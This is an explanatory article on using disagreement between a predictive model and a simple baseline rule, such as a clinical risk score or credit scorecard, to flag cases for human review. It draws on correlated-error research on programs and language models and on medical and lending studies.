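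Suppose each patient has a true risk, and each system's error is its output minus that risk. The gap between model and baseline is the model's error minus the baseline's error. If both put the risk 8 points too high, the gap is zero and the trigger doesn't flag the case. The average squared gap equals the model's average squared error plus the baseline's, minus twice the average product of the two errors. This has the same form as *m* + *b* − 2*c*, and the two expressions are identical when every output and every true answer is 0 or 1.

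Disagreement no longer means that exactly one system is wrong. If the true risk is 10%, a model estimate of 5% and a baseline estimate of 18% are both wrong, in opposite directions. When the estimates differ by no more than the tolerance, the model's error can still be as large as the baseline's error plus the tolerance. Widening the tolerance lowers both *r* and *f*, so each tolerance gives a different pair of rates.

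The gap can also say surprisingly little about the model. Let *s* be the typical size (standard deviation) of the model's errors, *S* that of the baseline's, and *ρ* the correlation between them, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. If both errors follow bell curves around zero, the model's expected error for a given gap is

gap × (*s*² − *ρsS*) / (*s*² + *S*² − 2*ρsS*).

Suppose a model is typically off by 3 points and the rule by 10. If their errors are uncorrelated and the two differ by 10 points, the model's expected error is 0.8 points, and the rule's error accounts for the rest of the gap. If the correlation is 0.3, the model's expected error is exactly zero whatever the gap. A large gap is then no more likely than a small one to accompany a large model error, so the hospital would be reviewing only the rule's mistakes.

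Nobody can observe a single patient's true risk, so the hospital has to estimate these errors for groups of patients. It can check each system's calibration among patients whose two risk estimates differ widely, as *Using machine learning to improve risk prediction* does for patients with heart pumps.

### Twenty-seven programs and a missile

Engineers faced the question of shared errors long before machine learning. From the late 1970s, some proposed having several teams write the same program separately and comparing the outputs. The Airbus A310 had two such programs controlling its wing flaps and slats, and the system disconnected after a short delay if they differed by more than a set threshold. Swedish railway signals turned red when their two programs disagreed. This approach relied on the assumption that teams working separately would make different mistakes.

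Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

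Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and the reported test statistic implies that independent failures would have produced about 126. The overlap was much greater for some pairs. For example, one Irvine program failed on all 323 cases where a particular Virginia program failed.

The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is sound in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. Others checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or that testing removes the idiosyncratic mistakes and leaves the shared ones. If the second explanation is right, a well-tested model's remaining errors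 might also be the shared ones.

Knight and Leveson tested only one small problem and did not claim that the result extends to others. They also counted a failure whenever any of 241 intermediate and final results was wrong. Two programs that failed on the same case may therefore have produced different wrong outputs, and comparing those outputs would still have revealed the failure. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people are experimenting with many versions of a program now that language models write them at little cost.

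### How often language models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives clear evidence that language models do not err independently, even when they come from competing companies. The study compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 349 models on 12,032 questions from another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given 33% and 13%.

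When a question has several possible answers, two models can both be wrong and still disagree, and a trigger would then catch the error. On the first leaderboard, this happened in 40% of the cases where both models were wrong. It was less common in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on 305 questions and found that failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among all 15 models was 84.3% accurate, below the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

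Kim and colleagues also found that two models' errors coincide more when the models come from the same company and, after allowing for that, when both models are more accurate. Newer models also share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses in 400 cases. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In *FinGREAT* (2026), a test on 483 financial passages, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6-Astra each failed on 35 passages, and 27 of these were the same for both models.

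Models' errors are also correlated when they give numerical answers, though the correlation can overstate how much their mistakes overlap. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 yes-or-no events and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), so luck in the outcome affects every forecaster's error in the same way. Two people who both gave every coin toss a 50% chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors without having made any mistake. This luck doesn't affect the gap between two forecasts.

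Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, avoid that problem by asking for quantities with known answers. They put 529 estimation questions to 15 open-weight models (models that anyone can download). The models' estimates all tended to be pulled towards about a million. After correcting for this, their average errors on each question still had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69. Asking one model thirty times and averaging its answers reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. Fortuna and Bertalanič list similar training text, features of the questions and mistakes in the answer key as possible causes. They found suspected mistakes in 5.5% of the key, too few to explain most of the pattern.

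Adding more checks may protect against shared errors less than the correlations between pairs of checks suggest. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 missed the same 17 (5.2%). A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2%. Chen also proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often three or more systems all fail together. For one rule and one model, the correlation and the two error rates are enough to calculate how often both fail. A hospital that runs two rules beside its model has to count directly how often all three fail on the same case.

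### What carries over to a hand-written rule

None of those checks was a simple rule, and a hand-written rule's errors have partly different causes. The HEART score is wrong mostly because it has only five items and ignores how they interact. It wasn't trained on internet text or put through any company's training process, so if language models fail together because of shared training, the score should avoid most of those shared errors.

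Other causes do carry over. Some of the hardest questions about Colombian law relied on a document that nobody had supplied, and one had a misprint in an answer option. Any system that works from the same incomplete or faulty record can err, whether or not it uses machine learning. Difficulty is another shared cause, as it was for the missile programs. An organisation that fits its scorecard and its model to the same past decisions also gives both the same bad examples.

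Older work on image recognition somewhat supports the idea that a simpler system makes different errors. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), a standard network's errors coincided more with those of another highly flexible network than with those of a deliberately restricted one. *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (2023) reports that models relying on similar image features make similar mistakes. But the overlap in mistakes varied widely among models with few features in common, so using a different method does not guarantee different errors.

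It is also not enough for a check to make different errors from the model. Hossain and colleagues ran five small open-weight models on the same 400 cases. The small models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of six leading models, but the small models were right only 66% of the time, against 89% for the leading ones. Since the task has two possible answers, we can put these averages into the formulas above, using *c* = *mb* + *ρ*√(*m*(1 − *m*)*b*(1 − *b*)). A leading model makes about 110 errors in 1,000 cases.

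| Check beside the leading model | Error correlation | Flagged per 1,000 | Errors caught, of 110 | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | 0.44 | 110 | 55 | 50% |
| A small open-weight model | 0.07 | 354 | 62 | 18% |

The small model catches seven more errors but requires 244 more reviews. Using a points score beside a capable model involves much the same trade-off, because the score raises more false alarms even if its errors are nearly unrelated to the model's. A lower correlation can also accompany a lower catch rate. In the thousand-patient example, when the model improves, the correlation between its errors and the rule's falls from 0.23 to 0.15, and the catch rate falls from 40% to 20%.

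A check does better when it is both reasonably accurate and different from the model it checks. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, compared generative language models with RoBERTa, an older and much smaller kind of model, which they trained on human-labelled examples of the task. One task was to sort politicians' tweets into civil and uncivil. For each pair of models, they divided the number of tweets both got wrong by the number at least one got wrong. This overlap averaged 0.52 between generative models and 0.24 between a generative model and RoBERTa. It would be about 0.13 if errors were independent. If the two models in a pair err equally often, disagreement catches 32% of a generative model's errors when the check is another generative model and 61% when it is RoBERTa. Two of the five generative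 entries were the same model with different prompts, which probably raises the overlap between generative models a little.

RoBERTa correctly classified 182 of the 298 tweets that all five generative entries misclassified. This is the most encouraging result for a check of a different kind, but RoBERTa is still a neural network trained for the exact task. It helped much less in another task, which included a category for unclear threats. There, it caught only one of the 44 unclear texts that all five generative entries missed.

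Few studies directly count how many of a model's errors a simple score would catch. *Explainable machine learning for predicting venous thromboembolism in septic shock patients* reports something close to such a count. Its random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, missed most of the dangerous blood clots in patients from another hospital. The study then looked up two simple scores, one counting signs of inflammation and the other grading organ failure, for 23 patients it describes as missed cases. Only one patient scored low on both, so the two scores together would have caught 22 of the 23, or 96%.

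The 96% figure is doubtful because the model's stated sensitivity of 0.4348 is exactly 10 out of 23, which suggests that 23 was the total number of patients with clots, not the number the model missed. Even if the figure is correct, it proves little. Septic shock is a severe infection with failing organs, so nearly every patient with it scores high, with or without a clot. If 96% of the patients without clots also scored high, the scores would do no better than chance.

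## Evidence from medicine: risk scores against machine learning

Hospitals usually learn within weeks or months whether a patient died or had a heart attack, so researchers can check which was right when a clinical score and a stronger predictor differed.

### Heart pumps and death within 90 days

Surgeons implant a left ventricular assist device, a mechanical pump, in people whose hearts can no longer move enough blood. Kilic, Dochtermann and colleagues (2021), in *Using machine learning to improve risk prediction in durable left ventricular assist*, studied 16,120 North American patients who received their first pump between 2006 and 2016. Within 90 days, 13.3% had died, and within a year, 23.1% had.

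The study compared two ways of predicting those deaths from facts known before the operation. Logistic regression adds up a weighted contribution from each fact and converts the total into a probability. Gradient boosting builds a long series of short decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Kilic and colleagues trained both on three quarters of the patients, tested them on the rest, and repeated the random split 1,000 times. For death within 90 days, gradient boosting ranked patients by risk somewhat better, with an AUC of 0.740 against 0.707 for logistic regression.

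They then used the regression's predictions to set three risk bands of equal size, with cut-offs at 7.6% and 14.0%, and applied the same cut-offs to gradient boosting. The two methods put 33.4% of the test patients in different bands. The table shows how many patients fell into each combination of bands and what share died within 90 days, with disagreements in bold.

| | Regression: low | Regression: intermediate | Regression: high |
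|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting: low | 3.4% of 844 | **4.2% of 189** | **0% of 10** |
| Gradient boosting: intermediate | **8.1% of 459** | 9.7% of 832 | **10.2% of 325** |
| Gradient boosting: high | **14.3% of 42** | **15.4% of 324** | 27.5% of 1,007 |

In all six cells where the two models disagreed, the observed death rate fell within the risk band that gradient boosting had assigned. For example, the regression rated 325 patients as high risk and gradient boosting rated them as intermediate. Of these, 10.2% died, below the 14.0% cut-off for high risk. For death within a year, gradient boosting's band was correct in four of the six cells. The regression's band was correct in the other two, one with 263 patients it had rated as high risk, of whom 27.4% died, and one with only 15 patients.

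The six-out-of-six result is somewhat fragile, because several cells fell only just inside gradient boosting's band. With three fewer deaths, the cell of 459 patients would have fallen in the regression's band, and with one fewer, the cell of 42 would have fallen outside gradient boosting's. A group's death rate also can't show which method was right about a particular patient. For example, gradient boosting moved the 459 patients up from low to intermediate risk, and about 422 of them were alive after 90 days.

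About 9.9% of the patients on whom the two methods disagreed (the bold cells) died, compared with 14.4% of the others, because both methods rated the sickest patients as high risk. A hospital that reviewed every disagreement would have reviewed a third of its patients but only about a quarter of those who died.

The regression was also a stronger baseline than a hospital would normally have. It was built from the same registry as the gradient boosting model, and software chose many of its variables. Kilic and colleagues cite earlier risk scores for these patients that reached AUCs of only 0.59 to 0.64 in validation. They could not test those scores because the registry lacked some of the items. A points score of that quality would probably have disagreed with gradient boosting more often and been wrong more often when it did.

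### Are the disputed patients harder to predict?

Where the two methods differed, gradient boosting predicted better than the regression, but both ranked patients much less accurately than where they agreed. Gradient boosting's AUC was 0.772 among patients whom both methods put in the same band and 0.623 among those they put in different bands. The regression's AUC fell from 0.752 to 0.536, barely better than chance. Kilic and colleagues conclude that doctors should have less confidence in either prediction when the two differ, and suggest giving such patients a range of risk instead of a single percentage.

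If disputed patients really are harder to predict, disagreement between the rule and the model is a useful warning even when the model is usually more accurate. But the AUC among these patients can also be low because their risks are similar. Ranking is easy if half the patients have a 1% risk and the other half 60%. If everyone's risk lies between 8% and 12%, even a forecaster who knew each patient's exact risk would score only a little above 0.5. Disputed patients tend to have similar risks because someone with a very high or very low risk is far from any cut-off, so both methods usually put them in the same band.

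The heart-pump figures fit this explanation. Where the methods agreed, death rates ranged from 3.4% in gradient boosting's low band to 27.5% in its high band. Where they differed, death rates ranged only from 4.0% to 15.3%, and 58% of the patients were in the middle band. An AUC calculated from gradient boosting's three bands, without its exact percentages, is about 0.72 where the methods agreed and 0.60 where they differed, a gap of 0.12 compared with the actual gap of 0.15.

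This calculation can't rule out that the range was narrow because gradient boosting failed to pick out the sickest of the disputed patients. Calibration provides a further check. If a method exaggerates the differences between patients, the slope of its calibration curve falls below the ideal value of 1. Among disputed patients, gradient boosting's slope was 0.99, so differences in its predictions matched differences in deaths almost exactly. The regression's slope was 0.165, so most of the differences it predicted were not real. However, gradient boosting predicted about 18% more deaths in this group than occurred, while the regression predicted about 9% more.

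The fall in AUC therefore seems to come mostly from a narrower spread of risk. A stricter test would be to reweight the patients so that both groups had a similar case mix and compare the AUCs again. Nguyen (2026), in *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index*, did this for a five-level triage scale that ranked patients aged 80 and over less well than younger adults. Reweighting reduced the gap in AUC only from 0.065 to 0.058, so measured differences in case mix explained little of it there. Kilic and colleagues did not try this with the heart-pump patients.

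A comparison of two ways to assess surgical risk suggests that the weaker one still adds useful information. In *Beyond static risk scores*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) used data on 6,000 patients from an American hospital database to compare a neural-network model with the ASA class, a grade of general health that anaesthetists assign by judgment. The model classed patients as high risk if their predicted risk of complications was 20% or more.

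| ASA class | Model | Patients | Had a complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 3,420 | 9.2% |
| Low | High | 312 | 21.8% |
| High | Low | 423 | 14.5% |
| High | High | 1,845 | 28.5% |

In both disagreement groups, the complication rate fell on the model's side of the 20% line. But patients the model rated low risk had complications more often if the anaesthetist had rated them high, 14.5% against 9.2%. Similarly, in the heart-pump table, patients in gradient boosting's high band died much less often when the regression put them in a lower band. This suggests that the true risk tends to lie between the two estimates, nearer the model's. The model's exact percentage may already reflect some of this, though, because patients both systems rate high probably have higher percentages than patients on whom they disagree.

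The 20% cut-off also favours the model, because an ASA class is not a probability and has no such cut-off. The result did not depend on the model's elaborate design, which simulates how a patient's condition changes over time. Two conventional methods also picked out patients from the low ASA classes, and these patients' odds of a complication were raised even further.

### Doctors who admit patients despite a low HEART score

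The two heart-pump methods used data from the same registry. A doctor at the bedside, by contrast, has information that the HEART score leaves out, so her disagreements with the score might be more informative. Wang, Chou and colleagues tested this in *Hospital Admission Despite Low-Risk History, Electrocardiogram, Age, Risk factors, and Troponin (HEART)* (2026), with 33,392 chest-pain patients who scored below 4 at six emergency departments in one American health system. Doctors overrode the score and admitted 2,101 of them, or 6.3%.

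Within thirty days, 1.90% of the admitted patients had a major cardiac event or died, compared with 0.26% of those who went home. After adjusting for the total score, age, hospital, heart failure, kidney disease and other factors, Wang and colleagues found that admitted patients had 5.16 times the odds of these outcomes (confidence interval 3.40 to 7.82).

The same figures can be used to test a review trigger, treating the score as the system under review and the doctor's override as the flag. Of the patients the score rated low risk, 120 went on to have an event, and doctors admitted 40 of them, a catch rate of 33%. Doctors also admitted 6.2% of the low-risk patients who had no event, which is the false-alarm rate. They admitted 2,101 low-risk patients in total, and picking that many at random would have found seven or eight of the 120. The overrides were therefore much better than chance,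 but the score and the doctors both missed the other 80 patients.

Much of what the doctors noticed could be written into a rule. They admitted 19 of the 21 patients who had two points for troponin despite a low total score. A troponin level that changed between tests greatly raised the odds of admission, and heart failure or kidney disease roughly doubled them. The HEART score includes none of these three factors. Local habit also mattered, since the odds of an override at one hospital were a fifth of those at another for otherwise similar patients.

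The fivefold odds partly reflect treatment after admission, because 29 of the 40 events among admitted patients were procedures to open or bypass an artery. Heart attacks were about equally rare in both groups, with one among the admitted patients and 11 among the much larger group who went home. Death rates differed more, at 0.48% for admitted patients and 0.06% for those who went home. Admission is unlikely to have caused that difference, but the study counted deaths from any cause and may have missed some deaths elsewhere after discharge. The doctors were good at recognising seriously ill patients, but this does not show that they were good at spotting hidden heart attacks.

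In that study the doctors had entered the scores themselves. In *Computerized Self-Reported Medical History Taking to Support Early Rule Out of Major* (Brandberg, Sundberg and colleagues, 2026), the treating doctors never saw the scores. Chest-pain patients in Stockholm answered questions on a tablet, and the researchers later calculated four risk scores. Depending on the score, up to 89 of the 528 patients whom doctors had admitted counted as low risk, and between none and four of these had a cardiac event within thirty days. Most admissions that went against a low-risk score were therefore false alarms for cardiac events, though some of these patients may have needed admission for another reason.

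### When the model is barely better

A more complex method does not always predict better than a simple one. Issa, Trad and colleagues (2026), in *Are machine learning models superior to logistic regression models to predict 30-day*, compared logistic regression with machine learning on 47,276 Americans aged 65 or over who had surgery for a broken hip. With ten variables each, the two had practically the same AUC for death within thirty days, about 0.75. Machine learning did better when it used everything recorded during and after the operation, with an AUC of 0.865 against 0.829 for logistic regression.

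To show how the calculators behave, Issa and colleagues chose 20 patients, ten of whom had died. Only one received both a low-risk and a high-risk rating. The logistic formulas gave this 88-year-old a 3% chance of dying, the two larger machine-learning models gave 4% and 5%, and the smallest gave 10%. The patient died, and Issa and colleagues count the case as a success for machine learning, although only the smallest model's estimate was much higher than that of the formulas.

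Smaller disagreements were more common. Judging by the rounded percentages, the ten-variable logistic formula and the 15-variable machine-learning model that Issa and colleagues put online placed five of the 20 patients in different bands. The machine-learning model was closer to the outcome in all five cases, giving a higher risk to the four patients who died and a lower risk to the one who survived. That is encouraging, but half the patients in this hand-picked sample died, a far higher share than among hip-fracture patients generally, so the sample can't show how often either model would be right in a hospital.

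Heart surgeons have had formal risk scores for more than two decades. In *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, Magouliotis, Sicouri and colleagues (2026) review attempts to improve on these scores with machine learning and find small gains. In the largest comparison they discuss, with more than 220,000 patients, machine learning had an AUC of about 0.83, compared with about 0.82 for EuroSCORE II, a widely used European score. Machine learning did not improve calibration.

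Because the gap is so small, a disagreement would give a reviewer little reason to side with either method. The review also describes two ways a score can become a poor baseline. As surgery improves, an old score overestimates risk, so a growing share of its disagreements with a newer model will be its own mistakes. A score can also be wrong for a whole group of patients. EuroSCORE II badly underestimates deaths after emergency repair of a torn aorta, and surgeons have a dedicated score for that operation based on nine facts.

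### Heart-attack criteria against an ECG model

Emergency doctors check for a raised ST segment, a section of the ECG trace, as a simple sign of a blocked coronary artery. If it is raised by at least 1 mm in two neighbouring leads, with higher thresholds for two of the chest leads, the patient meets the criteria for a STEMI (ST-elevation myocardial infarction) and needs an urgent procedure. A rule like this could serve as a baseline. Queen of Hearts, a neural network made by Powerful Medical, analyses the same trace for signs of blocked arteries, whether or not the ST segment is raised.

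Cooper, Genova and colleagues (2025), in *An artificial intelligence model for electrocardiogram detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, compared the two on 304 patients for whom doctors at a Houston hospital had called out the emergency heart team. Both were right about 170 patients and both were wrong about 34. They disagreed about the other 100, and the network was right about 82 of those.

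These numbers are weak evidence for the trigger. A hospital that reviewed all 100 disagreements would have found 18 of the network's 52 errors, while reviewing 100 patients at random would have found about 17. The network was usually right whether or not the simple rule agreed with it, and disagreement was almost no help in finding its errors. If the two had shared 36 errors instead of 34, random review would have found more.

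The criteria were a weak baseline in Houston, where they were only 62% accurate. Many patients there had already been treated elsewhere or resuscitated, which changes the ECG. Others had thickened heart muscle, which can raise the ST segment without any blockage. The official criteria exclude such patients, and a hospital could spare its reviewers some false alarms by labelling those cases as not comparable.

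The trigger would have done better at Stony Brook in New York. *Detecting Occlusion Myocardial Infarction with an AI-Powered ECG Model* (Hellerman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same network on 451 patients with a suspected blockage, at several confidence levels. When only high-confidence results counted as positive, the network and the criteria disagreed about 88 patients, and the network was wrong about 21 of them, a yield of 24%. That is more than twice the yield of random review.

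Hardly any of those 21 errors were missed blockages. The network missed 27 blocked arteries, and the criteria also missed 25 of them. If medium-confidence results also count as positive, the network missed 13, and the criteria missed all of them. The trigger would have flagged many patients whom the network wrongly sent for an urgent procedure, but almost none whose blockages it missed.

This happens because the criteria themselves miss so many blockages. They detected 68 of the 142 at Stony Brook, and *Artificial Intelligence in Acute Coronary Syndromes* cites an international evaluation in which they found only about a third. The blockages they do find are the obvious ones, which a good network also finds. A hospital that mainly fears missed heart attacks therefore needs a baseline that flags doubtful cases too, and has to accept the extra false alarms.

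Both studies included only patients whom doctors already suspected of having a blockage, so they can't show how the trigger would perform on everyone who arrives with chest pain. The Stony Brook paper gives two totals, 67 and 74, for the blockages that did not meet the criteria. The figures here use 74, the total in the paper's accuracy results.

### Language models against triage levels

Triage nurses decide how soon each patient should see a doctor. Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, gave DeepSeek-V3, a language model, nurses' notes from a Hong Kong emergency department, relevant passages from the official triage guidelines, and similar past cases. They then compared both the model's urgency levels and the nurses' original ones with what happened to 226 patients. The nurses were applying a written five-level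 guideline, though they were not themselves a simple rule.

Of 130 patients who turned out to need substantial treatment or a hospital bed, the language model rated 124 as urgent and the nurses 117. Wong and Wong don't report how often the two were wrong about the same patient, but their test statistics imply it. The language model and the nurses disagreed about whether a patient was urgent in 22 cases, and the language model was right in 14. It was right in all seven disagreements about seriously ill patients and in seven of the 15 about patients with milder problems.

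The language model rated six seriously ill patients as non-urgent, and the nurses made the same mistake with all six. As at Stony Brook, the trigger would not have caught the most dangerous errors. The table gives the results of the two ECG studies and the triage study in terms of the earlier formulas. The last column shows how many of the ill patients missed by the model the trigger would have sent for review.

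| Comparison | Model errors | Flagged | Errors caught | *r* | *f* | Yield | Yield of random review | Missed patients caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues, 304 patients | 52 | 100 | 18 | 35% | 33% | 18% | 17% | Not reported |
| Hellerman and colleagues, 451 patients, high confidence | 48 | 88 | 21 | 44% | 17% | 24% | 11% | 2 of 27 |
| The same patients, medium or high confidence | 48 | 108 | 31 | 65% | 19% | 29% | 11% | 0 of 13 |
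| Wong and Wong, 226 patients | 25 | 22 | 8 | 32% | 7% | 36% | 11% | 0 of 6 |

The Hong Kong result is based on very few patients. The language model also worked from notes the nurses wrote, which may explain some of the errors they shared.

Language models don't always beat the triage levels that clinicians assign. In *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, a language model picked the sicker child from each of many pairs. When one child was admitted to hospital and the other went home, the model chose correctly 85% of the time, while the clinicians' levels were right 91% of the time. The model did at least as well as those levels at predicting deaths and long stays in intensive care. It tended to err by rating younger children as sicker. When it compared an infant with a sicker adolescent, it was right only about half the time, so a disagreement over a teenager would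 be especially worth reviewing.

A baseline can also agree with a model in every case and still miss the model's mistakes. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From risk classification to clinical action*, gave 20 cases to five chatbots, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4. An international rule sorts people with diabetes into four categories by their risk of foot ulcers, and every chatbot chose the correct category in every case. But in 11 of the 100 answers, the chatbot's advice on whether to refer the patient to a specialist differed from an expert panel's. A trigger that compared only the risk categories would have flagged none of those 11. The cases were unusually tidy, with findings always in the same order.

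### How rarely studies report who was right

Very few comparisons follow up the cases in which a score and a model differ. Magouliotis and colleagues found that most machine-learning studies in cardiac surgery report only how well each model ranks patients. Of the three studies in the table above, only the one by Cooper and colleagues gives the full count of which method was right. Readers have to work out the counts for the other two from the published results.

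Some studies can't show whether the doctor or the model was right when they disagreed, because they treat the doctor's judgement as correct. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared the triage levels chosen by seven language models with those doctors had assigned to 39,375 patients in Thessaloniki. The best two models matched the doctors' level in about 62% of cases. The study counted every disagreement as the model's error, even if the doctor had misjudged the patient.

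Large studies of hospital warning scores include patient outcomes but tend to report them for each score separately. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) awards points for abnormal vital signs such as pulse and breathing rate, and a later version, NEWS2, is standard across the English health service. According to *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, NEWS2 does not use age, frailty or laboratory results and raises many false alarms. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared the original NEWS with eCART, a machine-learning score, across 362,926 hospital stays, in 16,693 of which the patient deteriorated.

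| Score | Stays with an alert | Deteriorations caught | Deteriorations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS, 5 points or more | 115,301 | 14,055 | 2,638 |
| eCART, at a similar catch rate | 73,761 | 13,989 | 2,704 |

eCART caught almost as many deteriorations with far fewer alerts. A hospital that used eCART and kept NEWS as its baseline would want to know how many of the 2,704 missed patients NEWS would have flagged. These totals only show that the answer lies somewhere between 66 and all 2,704, a catch rate of anything from 2% to 100%. They do put a floor under the workload, because NEWS raised an alert without eCART in at least 41,540 stays.

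## Evidence from lending: credit scores against machine learning

Lenders have used points-based scores since the 1950s, and American bank supervisors have long told them how to count the cases in which staff depart from the score. Outcomes are harder to observe in lending than in medicine, because a loan can take two years to go bad and a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

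### How a scorecard turns an application into a decision

A scorecard is a table of questions with points for each possible answer. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024) describes how banks build one. It is a chapter of the examiners' manual of the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), and some of its text dates from 2007. The modeller collects past applications, normally at least 1,000 that became good accounts, 1,000 that became bad ones (typically 90 days or more behind) and about 750 that the bank refused. The modeller then uses statistical analysis to narrow hundreds of candidate facts to a few useful ones, such as time with the current employer, type of residence and past credit performance, and to assign the points. The bank adds up each applicant's points and lends if the total reaches a cut-off.

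Suppose, using invented points, that an applicant gets 30 for three years in her job, 20 for renting, 15 for two years at her address, 90 for never missing a payment and 50 for using less than half of her card limits. Her total is 205, and with a cut-off of 200 she gets the loan. The two-question tree described earlier would have refused her because of her three years in the job.

The total ranks applicants but doesn't by itself show how many will default. To estimate that, the bank needs an odds chart built from its own past loans. *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gives an example of a chart going out of date. At a score of 200 there were once 60 good accounts for every bad one, and later only 30. The chance of a bad account had risen from 1.6% to 3.2%, so the chart was badly calibrated even though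 the score still ranked people correctly.

An outsider's ability to check a scorecard depends on who owns it. A bank that built its own can show a reviewer every question and every point, but the best-known American scores come from companies that keep their formulas confidential. A reviewer can compare two FICO scores, which range from 300 to 850, but can't recalculate either one. The companies publish only the main factors and rough weights, which for FICO are 35% for payment history, 30% for amounts owed, 15% for the length of the credit history, and 10% each for new credit and the mix of credit types. These scores are simple to use but not transparent, so they make a poorer baseline than their familiarity suggests.

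The secrecy matters when an input is wrong. The FDIC notes that if a bank doesn't report a customer's credit limit, the formula may use her highest balance to date instead. She then appears to be using most of her credit, and her score falls. With an in-house scorecard, a reviewer could find the line responsible and correct it.

### When two scores disagree

Card lenders used a version of the disagreement trigger before they used much machine learning. In a dual-scoring matrix, the bank gives each applicant two scores, usually one from the application form and one from a credit bureau, each with its own cut-off. It accepts applicants who pass both and rejects those who fail both. The FDIC calls applicants who pass only one a "gray area" and sees an opportunity there, because the group includes good customers a single score would have rejected and bad ones it would have accepted.

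The manual recommends tracking losses for each combination of scores and then moving the cut-offs. So the bank uses disagreement mainly to learn about groups of applicants, and once it knows that a combination loses money, it no longer needs a person to look at each case.

### Low-side and high-side overrides

Lenders call it an override when someone approves or refuses an applicant against the score. A low-side override approves a person below the cut-off, and a high-side override refuses a person above it. The FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2024) sorts overrides by reason. Staff make an informational override when they know something the score leaves out, as in Meehl's broken-leg example. They make a policy override when the bank has a special rule for that kind of application, and an intuitional override when they simply judge differently.

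Override rates are easy to misread because they use different denominators. Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 applicants score above the cut-off, and the bank refuses 300 of them but approves 200 of the 4,000 below. The high-side override rate (300 of 6,000) and the low-side rate (200 of 4,000) are both 5%. Overrides also make up 5% of all the bank's decisions, but only 3.4% of its approvals (200 of 5,900). A bank can also lower its rate by leaving cases out of the count. Some banks sent everyone who scored between 190 and 210 points to an analyst and excluded those cases, a practice the OCC called inappropriate.

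Neither the OCC nor the San Francisco Fed gives a normal rate of overrides. The OCC told banks to set their own maximum rate, track overrides by reason, and phase out any type that did not prove effective. The San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second Review Process* adds that frequent overrides suggest a mismatch between the score and what the lender wants.

Harding and Vasconcelos (2022), in *Managers Versus Machines*, studied 37,449 ratings of 4,414 business customers at a large American bank between 2010 and 2018. A scorecard proposed a rating from 1 (safest) to 15, and a manager set the final one. Managers often overrode the scorecard, usually towards higher risk and mostly in the middle of the scale. They moved some firms from 7 to 13. How much they changed the rating depended partly on the manager and the industry.

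Machine learning could reproduce the managers' final ratings with more than 95% accuracy, which suggests that much of their judgement followed regular patterns that a better scorecard could have included. But that figure also counts the ratings the managers left unchanged. It was also hard to tell whether the managers were right, because the data contained only 359 defaults and the bank often renegotiated loans before they failed.

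*Rules Versus Discretion in Bank Lending Decisions* (Steffen, Puri and Rocholl, 2012) provides better evidence about outcomes, from Germany. It found that loan officers used discretion widely, especially for existing customers and those of medium credit quality. Loans approved at an officer's discretion performed no differently from other loans. If the rule had any predictive value, applicants who needed an exception should have done worse on average, so this result reflects well on the officers. It doesn't cover the applicants they turned away.

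When American mortgage lenders override underwriting software, they tend to be stricter than it is. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, compared lenders' decisions with recommendations from government-backed software that cannot use race. Many lenders added tougher standards of their own. The researchers found that, after allowing for the recommendation, credit score, debts and other risk factors, lenders refused Black applicants about 2 percentage points more often than white ones, and Hispanic and Asian applicants about 1 point more often. A study of the early 1990s had found gaps of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants. The least strict lenders had gaps close to zero, and Bhutta and colleagues attribute at least part of the remaining gaps to risks their data don't include. Even so, a review trigger lets people depart from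 a score case by case, which gives them room to treat similar applicants differently.

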